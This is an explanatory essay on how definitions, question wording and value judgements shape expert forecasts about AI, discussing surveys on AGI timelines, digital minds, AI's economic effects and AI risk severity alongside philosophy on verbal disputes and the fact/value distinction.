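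People often can't define their words that neatly, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a part of their original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than words, and they can argue about that claim directly. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. When two people have offered rival definitions, they can also replace the word with a new one for each definition, such as "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", and see whether they disagree about either.

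"AGI" is a good candidate for this treatment. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of it. Besides the one about economically valuable work, one requires AGI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others require it to automate AI research, or to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

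To find out whether the economist and the researcher disagree about the future, an organiser could ban the term "AGI" and ask both for all three dates. If their answers match, they disagreed only about what the term means. If the economist expects companies to take thirty years to reorganise and the researcher expects five, they disagree about how fast companies will adopt AI, and they can look for evidence. The economist could point out that American factories saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. The researcher could reply that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues think that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that much of it remains among people who share both definitions and data.

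The test can also expose false agreement, which is harder to notice. If the researcher and the economist both answer "2040", but the researcher means a laboratory demonstration and the economist means mass unemployment, their survey answers will match and nobody will have a reason to ask what they meant.

Some verbal disputes matter a great deal. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where the consequences depend on whether a word applies. Whether the Riemann hypothesis counts as "solved" under the Clay Institute's rules is also partly a verbal question, and the institute's million-dollar prize depends on the answer.

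### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that wording affects AI forecasts. It reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching this point by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

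An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date experts give for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date they give for tasks, or earlier. But in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later.

They also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The table shows the median raw answers, which come from a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

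| What machines could do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Some researchers were asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task, and their median answer was in 20 years. Others were asked how likely this was within 20 years, and their median answer was 30 percent. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and got an even chance in 17 years from the first question and in 34 from the second. They didn't know which question gave more accurate answers, so they weighted both equally, and their well-known date of 2047 falls between about 2040 and about 2057.

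Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave occupations a much later date than tasks, but they offer several possible explanations. One is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the group asked about occupations may have been allowing for wars and disasters. A rough calculation makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. The forecast for tasks reaches 80 percent in 2110. To lower that to 50 percent, people would have to believe there was nearly a 40 percent chance of a disruption that permanently stopped progress. Even then, the forecast for occupations would be above 30 percent by 2051, but the actual figure was 20 percent.

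Another explanation is that the occupations group answered other questions first. They made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines would take over. Thinking of the hardest job they could may well have made them more cautious about "all occupations". The task group had no such exercise.

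Respondents may also have misread the question. Grace and colleagues suspect that some thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or took "full automation" to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines. The second mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording excluded it. (Language models drafted most of their review, and people checked it.)

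Adamczewski found that, for the years 2080 and 2100, many people put the chance of automating every occupation near zero and many others put it near certainty, with fewer in between. This is probably because people interpreted the word "occupations" differently. If the split came from opposite views of the technology, a similar split should appear in the answers about tasks, and it doesn't.

The survey gives little reason to think that most respondents already had a date in mind. The organisers assigned the wordings at random, so the groups probably held similar views beforehand, and many people who said 2047 or so would presumably have given a far later date if they had received the other question. They probably worked out an answer from whatever the wording brought to mind. Their answers are still useful, though they are better evidence that researchers had become more impressed by AI than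 they are of any particular year. Under the same wording, the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for tasks also moved earlier. Even the form of the question that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years that the two forms combined had given in 2022.

Adamczewski found that the survey's date for tasks had been reported far more widely than its date for occupations. He recommends combining the two and showing how widely opinions range. The combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The middle half of the researchers' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Showing the range is a clear improvement, but the combined date is harder to defend. If the two questions mean different things, 2073 answers neither. If they mean the same thing, the two answers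 can't both be right, and 2073 is a compromise between them.

Later surveys have not explained the gap. The organisers ran their survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median of 2050, from spring 2026, is close to 2047, but it covers only non-physical work and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

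### Counting digital minds

Researchers who ask about AGI can at least list the tasks they have in mind, which is harder to do for consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports forecasts from 67 people about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants, surveyed in February and March 2025, included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 people from AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The median participant spent 68 minutes on the survey.

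The median participant gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that somebody will create one. The median chance of one existing was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea seriously. The choice of participants affects the result, because the median for 2040 was about 50 percent among the digital minds specialists and the AI researchers, 35 percent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among the forecasters.

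Caviola and Saad also asked how quickly the population of digital minds would grow, measured by "welfare capacity", the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally in itself. They told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median participant expected all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. A few expected this growth to take centuries or never happen.

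The factual part of this question is already difficult. Some participants thought that experience depends on how a system functions, and others that it might need a biological body. Banning the word "conscious" doesn't help much, because two people could agree about every circuit in a machine and everything it does, and still disagree about whether it feels anything. Philosophers disagree about whether such a dispute is verbal. Chalmers, who took part in the survey, thinks that it is real and that there are no more basic words for stating it. He therefore calls "conscious" a bedrock term, along with the moral "ought". Daniel Dennett held that once people have settled what a system can do, any further question about its consciousness is empty.

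"Welfare capacity" raises further conceptual problems. Participants pointed out that nobody knows the outer limits of human happiness and suffering, so the unit of measurement is unclear. The total also depends on what counts as one mind. Suppose five experts agree that a company is running a million copies of a conscious model. Two count the model as one mind with the welfare capacity of one human, and three count each copy as a separate mind with that capacity. The median estimate is then the capacity of a million humans. If one of the three changes her mind about how to count, the median falls to the capacity of one human, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

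Caviola and Saad could not find a suitable rule for counting minds, but decided that most answers probably wouldn't depend much on the rule. That is reasonable for people who expect rapid growth. The median forecasts reach the welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year and a billion after five, so a millionfold difference in counting would move the date by only about four years. But for someone who expects slow growth, the same difference could move it by centuries. One participant thought that enough welfare capacity might already exist, spread across brief conversations with language models.

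The question also contains moral assumptions. A participant who thinks that love and friendship are part of a good life will require more for human-level welfare than one who counts only pleasure and pain. Some participants doubted that it is valid to add up the welfare of different beings, or to compare a machine's with a person's. One held that positive welfare does not exist. These participants could not simply correct one another's estimates, because they didn't agree on whether there was a shared quantity to estimate or what it would include.

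Caviola and Saad acknowledge most of this. They write that the notion of welfare capacity is ambiguous and that "it is unclear how best to disambiguate it". They expected such problems and encouraged people to answer according to their best interpretation. They think some answers formed patterns clear enough to reflect meaningful beliefs rather than random noise. That may be true, but people with similar backgrounds can also interpret an unclear question in the same way, and most participants reported some connection to communities such as effective altruism or AI safety. Even if the median of five years turned out to be correct, it would be unclear exactly what had happened after five years. The written answers are more useful than the medians, as Caviola and Saad suggest, because they show which question each person was answering.

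### What a sharper question leaves out

The obvious remedy is to define terms more tightly. For its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute specified how good an AGI must be, at which jobs and at what cost. Forecasters therefore no longer have to guess whether an AGI must be able to do a plumber's job, or whether a system too expensive for anyone to use would count. The definition can still be confusing, because the main text of the institute's summary compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote compares it with "the top human performance". Participants in the digital minds survey had similar trouble with a looser definition, under which AGI "matches or outperforms" humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. One read "almost all" as 99 percent of American jobs. Another noticed that "matches or outperforms" could describe what a system can do or what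 it actually does in the economy.

A definition can also become clearer by leaving out something important. Caviola and Saad told participants to ignore any digital mind with much less welfare capacity than a human, to avoid debates about huge numbers of very simple minds. One participant replied that the simple minds would probably come first and quickly outnumber people, and that their combined welfare capacity might rival humanity's within a year or two. Someone worried about suffering in machines would want to know about those systems.

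Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem on public forecasting sites. A site can only score a question about AGI if the question has criteria that somebody can check, and these usually describe something narrower and easier to achieve than what most people mean by AGI. That probably makes the forecasts earlier. In early 2026, the forecast on Metaculus was about 2033, well before the 2047 forecast in the survey of researchers. But the Metaculus forecasters were different people answering a different question, more than two years after the survey. Nobody can tell from the two dates alone how much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI.

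Questions about concrete indicators avoid the word "AGI". In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a measure used by METR, the length of software task (in hours of expert human work) that an AI can complete with 80 percent success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. An earlier question used LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that new results already suggested the experts were substantially too pessimistic.

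These questions work well as forecasts because their meaning is clear and the answers arrive soon enough to show who was wrong. But they are about software, so a minister who wants to know whether accountants will keep their jobs has to rely on somebody's judgement about how results on a programming test relate to accountants' employment. Organisers can ask a dozen precise questions to cover more topics, but someone still has to decide what the answers mean together, and experts may disagree about that as much as they did about AGI.

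Interviews before the survey can at least reveal how people understand the questions. Grace and colleagues could have learned what researchers pictured when they read "all occupations" by running card-sorting sessions like those of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, in which the interviewer also asks whether other people would group the terms the same way. Such sessions would be far too slow for 2,778 people, but a few dozen might have been enough to find the main interpretations. A quicker check would be to give some respondents both questions and ask them to explain any difference between their dates. Some would notice a mistake and correct it, and others might explain a distinction that the organisers had missed.

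Chalmers suggests that people stop asking what a thing really is and ask instead what they need it to do. For AGI, the answer depends on who is asking. A labour ministry mainly needs to know when employers will use such systems widely. A security agency needs to know when a laboratory will first have a model that could help with a serious cyberattack, which may happen long before anything deserves to be called AGI. In war games that Sarma and colleagues cite, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected to have. If the ministry and the agency each ask experts their own question, they will get different dates, and neither will have to decide which is the date of AGI.

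## How to tell a factual disagreement from a disagreement about values

Nadia and Tom could agree on what "safe" means and on everything the new model will do, and still disagree about whether its developer should release it. Tom may think that even a small chance of helping a criminal is reason enough to hold the model back, while Nadia thinks the benefits to everybody else matter more. They disagree about a normative question, which is a question about what is good, right, fair or acceptable. An empirical question is about what is, was or will be the case. Most arguments about AI involve both kinds of question, and forecasts can help only with the empirical ones.

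### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality would reason for a while about what is the case and then, without explanation, start writing about what ought to be. According to Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, he seems to mean that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words.

Suppose a minister argues that because AI will eliminate ten million jobs by 2050, the government should slow it down. Her argument needs another premise, such as that governments should prevent job losses on that scale. Someone who wants people to work less could accept her forecast but want the government to speed AI up. Neither of them could work out which premise to add from a more accurate forecast.

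Philosophers disagree about how much Hume meant to rule out. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu divides most readings into two groups. In one, Hume denies that "ought" ever follows logically from "is", and in the other he only points out difficulties that a careful writer could overcome. Qu rejects both and argues that Hume ruled out every form of inference from "is" to "ought", not just logical deduction. Even on the mildest reading, the minister still has to explain how she got from her forecast to her policy.

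### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their wishes or plans cannot both be satisfied. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes, a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

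Most disputes involve disagreements about both facts and values. When a union and a company argue about wages, they want different things, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company could pay and still make a profit. If both sides accept an accountant's answers to these factual questions but still want different wages, Stevenson says the ethical issue is unresolved. The ethical dispute is over once they agree on a wage, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary*, Oxford University Press' summary of one of his essays, adds that attitudes also determine which beliefs are relevant to a dispute.

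Stevenson thought that moral judgements are at least partly attitudes, and that reason may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes. But people who believe that moral questions have true answers can use his distinction too. They would say that the union and the company disagree about a moral truth, and that the accountant's figures may not be enough to establish it.

A question about other people's attitudes is empirical. Pollsters can find out whether Americans would accept a ban on some kind of AI, even though each person they ask answers partly from her values.

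Stevenson's distinction suggests testing a dispute by asking whether it would survive if both sides agreed on every relevant fact. A dispute that would end is factual, one that would continue as before is about values, and one that would shrink is about both. The two sides must first mean the same thing by their words, or a dispute about concepts will look like one about values. They must also include every fact that either side considers relevant, since people with different values will consider different facts relevant. Because nobody can supply facts about the future, they have to imagine agreeing on probabilities instead.

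By this test, LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about extinction looks mostly factual, because they would have much less to argue about if they agreed on how advanced AI would behave.

### Should governments pause AI development?

Suppose Ruth wants governments to agree on a ten-year pause in developing more capable AI, and Omar opposes it. Much of their disagreement could be factual. They may disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, how much ten more years of safety research would lower that risk, and how many patients would die waiting for treatments that AI might have helped to find. They may also disagree about whether some company or army would secretly continue development during the pause.

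Now suppose they come to agree on all the numbers. The chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is 2 percent without a pause and 1.5 percent with one. By delaying medicine, the pause would cause 50 million deaths. Lowering the risk by half a percentage point would save 40 million lives on average, so among people alive today the pause would cause 10 million more deaths on average than it prevented. If Ruth had supported the pause only because she thought it would lower the risk by five points, which would save 400 million lives on average, she should now change her mind.

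But she may have been thinking of future people. Extinction would also prevent them from being born, and if she gives their lives even a little weight, the pause is by far the better choice. Omar may reply that nobody is harmed by never being born, and they could disagree about this even if they agreed about every probability.

Ruth may also be less willing to gamble. The 40 million figure is an average of an outcome in which AI kills nobody and one in which it kills everybody. She might accept 50 million deaths to make extinction less likely. Omar compares the averages, so he treats a risk of extinction the same as many separate accidents with the same expected number of deaths.

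Even if they agreed about all of this, they might still disagree about liberty. To enforce a pause, governments might have to monitor what people do with large computers. How much monitoring they would need is a factual question, but how much they are entitled to impose is a question about values. Omar could accept that the pause would save lives and still think that governments have no right to enforce it.

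The result of the test also depends on which facts the two sides agree on. If both were convinced that a pause would collapse within a month, both would probably oppose it, even if they still disagreed about future people and liberty. Someone who wants to know whether a dispute is about values should therefore try several sets of assumptions. A difference in values may lead the two sides to opposite conclusions when the risk is 2 percent but not when it is zero or 50 percent.

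### What economists expect from AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly asked the same people what AI would be able to do, how that would affect the American economy, and which economic policies they supported. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey. After removing those who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from the AI industry and 25 from policy research). They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the pool of famous economists such as Nobel laureates. The researchers partly corrected for this by giving more weight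 to groups that were under-represented by experience or continent.

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes good literature reviews, does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
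- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, and writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person, but nobody had to be using it. On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave slow progress 45.0 percent and rapid progress 12.6 percent, while the public gave them 40.8 and 18.1 percent. The slow scenario already looks dated in one respect. In it, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but AI had a large part in proving the Riemann hypothesis four years before the deadline.

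Participants then forecast the economy twice, once as they expected it to develop and once assuming rapid progress. For most outcomes, they also gave forecasts for the two slower scenarios. The table shows the economists' medians. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Outcome | 2030, as expected | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, as expected | 2050, if progress is rapid |
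|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, averaged over the previous five years | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth owned by the richest tenth | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Even economists who expected considerable progress in AI mostly expected the economy to keep growing at about 2.4 percent a year, the rate when the survey began. They pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars could hold growth back. Even under rapid progress, they expected growth and wealth concentration at levels the United States has seen before. Its economy grew by about 4 percent a year between 1951 and 1973, and the richest tenth last owned 80 percent of its wealth in the late 1930s.

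AI experts expected 5.3 percent growth in 2050 if progress is rapid, but no group's median was close to the 30 percent that some writers have discussed. Economists were much less sure about this scenario. Their median range for growth, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was 1 to 7 percent.

The researchers used these forecasts to estimate how many jobs rapid progress would eliminate. Participation would fall from its current 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid, and to 59.2 percent if it is slow. The difference of 4.2 points corresponds to about 11 million people in today's population, which they rounded to 10 million. They warned that this estimate does not isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

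### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

In 2025 a writer named Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the forecasts into four parts.

The researchers started with the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of each economist's growth forecasts. Each economist had given one set of these figures overall and another assuming rapid progress, and the researchers fitted a bell curve to each set. An economist's overall forecast should be a mixture of her forecasts with and without rapid progress, weighted by the probabilities she gives them. The researchers could therefore use the two curves and her probability of rapid progress to calculate her forecast for slow and moderate progress combined. They dropped economists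 whose answers could not fit together in this way.

The next step was to pool the curves. This is like drawing a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities, then an economist (more often one who considers that scenario likely), and then a growth rate from that economist's curve for the scenario. The growth rate varies between draws for four reasons. Each economist is unsure which scenario will occur and how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Economists also differ in the probability they give to rapid progress and in their central growth forecasts for the same scenario.

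Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Both are fairly sure of their growth forecasts within each scenario, with standard deviations of 0.9 percentage points for rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

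To find how much their disagreement about capabilities contributes, start with their probabilities, 40 and 10 percent. Each is 15 points from the average of 25, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. The pooled growth forecast is 7.6 percent for rapid progress, where the first forecaster counts four times as much because she gives it four times the probability, and 2.24 percent otherwise. Multiplying the variance by the square of the difference between these growth rates gives

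0.0225 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 0.65.

The total variance is 6.05, so disagreement about capabilities accounts for about 11 percent of it. The table compares the imaginary forecasts with the real economists' forecasts of growth in 2030.

| Source of variance | Imaginary forecasters | Economists, GDP growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
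| Disagreement between forecasters about growth in a given scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will occur | 11% | 0.3% |

The imaginary pair fit Cunningham's description because they disagree more about capabilities than about effects, but the economists don't fit it. Disagreement makes up 16.4 percent of the variance in the economists' forecasts, and nearly all of it is about how AI would affect growth at a given level of capability. AI experts showed the same pattern, with disagreement about effects making up 14.3 percent of the variance and disagreement about capabilities 0.5 percent.

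The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is, and the middle half of them gave it a probability between 6.7 and 20 percent. But if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts differed by much more even when they all assumed rapid progress. The middle half of those forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

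The two kinds of uncertainty within each forecaster together account for about 84 percent of the variance, so agreement alone would remove little of it. But for participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for almost 40 percent, so agreement would make a bigger difference.

One weakness of the comparison with Cunningham is that two economists who assumed rapid progress may have pictured different things. One may have imagined brilliant software but clumsy robots, while the other imagined both working well. The method would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues admit this but think the effect was small, because participants' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

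The method also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts economists' wide disagreement about which of the two was likelier as disagreement about effects. Their median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so correcting this might make the 0.3 percent several times larger without changing the conclusion. The sample may also have lacked people with the most extreme expectations for AI. The study is therefore good evidence about disagreement among economists, but weaker evidence about the disagreement between economists and people in the industry who expect explosive growth.

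### Forecasting a policy and supporting it

All four sources of variance are factual. The last part of the survey also involved values. Participants forecast how each of six policies would affect growth and labour-force participation, and said whether the government should adopt it. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2030, which do not assume rapid progress, and the shares of economists and of the public who supported each policy.

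| Policy | Effect on annual growth (points) | Effect on participation (points) | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Better unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI (about $120 billion a year) | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income ($1,000 a month) | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
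| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job for any adult who wants one | 0 | +1 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but it had the least support among them. Most of them supported better unemployment insurance, even though they expected it to change neither measure. Karger and colleagues conclude that broader economic and social considerations mattered more to economists than these two measures.

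Differences in the forecasts don't explain much of the gap between economists and the public either. The median member of the public expected the job guarantee to raise participation by 2 points, twice as much as the median economist, which could account for some of the difference in support. But superforecasters expected a gain of 1.7 points, nearly as large as the public's, and only 28.9 percent of them supported the policy.

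The survey can't show that the rest of the gap is about values, because it covered the policies' effects on only two outcomes, and people may have made different factual assumptions about everything else. Some economists dismissed the guaranteed jobs as expensive make-work, which is largely a claim about what the programme would cost and what its workers would produce. If a supporter expects the workers to repair bridges and an economist expects them to fill in forms, they disagree about the facts, even if both forecast the same rise in participation.

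Hardship could explain the support for unemployment insurance in the same way. The proposal would pay displaced workers 75 percent of their old salary for up to 18 months. An economist who expects no effect on growth or participation might still support it because she expects it to keep families in their homes, which the survey didn't measure. A reader made a related complaint in a comment on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, asking about people's energy bills and access to water and education.

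To apply the working test properly, organisers would have to give both groups the same detailed list of consequences and ask again. Suppose they told everybody to assume what the job guarantee would cost, who would pay, how many people would join and how useful their work would be. If 35 percent of economists and 50 percent of the public then supported it, the gap would have shrunk from 43 points to 15. About two thirds of it would have come from different factual assumptions, and the remainder would probably reflect different values, such as how much it matters that everyone can have a job. (It would be a further question whether the economists' values deserved more weight than anyone else's.)

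People can accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether it counts for or against a policy. Economists expected a universal basic income to reduce labour force participation by two percentage points. Someone who worries about the tax base will count that against the policy, but someone who thinks parents and carers should be able to stop working may see it as the policy's purpose.

### Words that describe and judge at once

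Several philosophers have objected that facts and values are too entangled to separate. Words such as "cruel", "brave" and "selfish" describe and evaluate at the same time, and philosophers call the ideas behind them thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that even if "selfish" is always a criticism, an act is selfish only if the person put herself ahead of others to some degree.

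Drawing a sharp line between fact and value requires splitting a word like "cruel" into a pure description and an attitude. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can give the description without using "cruel" or a synonym. First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* explains that "causing deep suffering" does not work, because early doctors and dentists caused suffering without being cruel, and because "deep" is itself partly a value judgement.

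Words for tools and roles cause a milder version of the problem. *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* (2005) observes that anybody who knows what a pen is knows that a good one must write legibly. The step from "this pen doesn't write legibly" to "this is a bad pen" therefore seems to need no moral premise. Similarly, engineers who find that a monitoring program misses most attacks can call it a bad monitor without first debating ethics. But they can't work out from the program's purpose whether a government ought to monitor people.

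Thick concepts are harder to deal with in a forecasting question. Suppose experts estimate the chance that AI will manipulate voters in an election. After the election, they agree that a chatbot sent two million people true stories chosen to frighten them, and that this changed some votes. One expert calls this manipulation and another calls it ordinary campaigning. By the working test, their dispute looks normative, because they still disagree after agreeing on the facts. Putnam could reply that whether the chatbot manipulated anyone is one of the facts, so the experts never agreed on all of them.

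He would have a point, and it means that the test can't classify every statement as either factual or evaluative. Organisers don't need it to, because they can use the method Chalmers proposed for verbal disputes and ban the word "manipulate". Experts can then forecast how many people the chatbot will contact, whether its messages will be true, whether it will admit to being a machine and how many votes it will change. People on both sides need to be able to check these answers, but the answers don't have to add up to a definition of manipulation, which is the kind of analysis Putnam thought impossible for "cruel". The remaining dispute is mainly about whether such campaigning is acceptable, which counting more messages or votes won't settle.

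Putnam rejected an absolute dichotomy between facts and values, but not every use of the distinction. The British philosopher Bernard Williams accepted that people can't avoid thick terms in practice, but still defended a distinction on metaphysical grounds. An organiser can leave that debate open, since she only has to decide which parts of a dispute to give to forecasters. This is easier when the value judgement is visible in the wording, as in "manipulate" or "ought", than when it is part of a number, such as a rating of how severe a harm would be.

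## Value judgements inside estimates that look factual

A survey can contain value judgements even if it never asks for any. The people who write the questions have to decide which outcomes count as harm and how bad each one is relative to the others. Respondents then give probabilities for outcomes that someone else has already rated for harm. A Delphi study of 272 experts is a clear example, partly because its organisers published their whole scale of harm and discussed its faults.

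### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They could read one another's reasons between rounds, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks ranged from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems and only 34 to rate environmental harm. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years.

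She did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

In the first scenario, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. In the second, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5.

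| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) were the other two risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations.

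These numbers are very high, partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The definition of catastrophe matters even more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and participants put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. In the Delphi study, a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough.

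### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. Here are four of them, without the "negligible" level.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
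| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

Each row treats very different things as equally bad. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and admit that such comparisons are difficult. Their scale nevertheless equates it with between 1 and 99 deaths.

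The scale also implies a price for a human life, and the price changes from row to row. At the top of "substantial", 99 casualties correspond to $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of "severe", a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each. At the bottom of "catastrophic", the figure is $100,000. American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, and at that price $100 billion is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths. The organisers didn't intend the scale as a price list, but the prices affect the results because a risk counted as catastrophic if it crossed either the death threshold or the dollar threshold.

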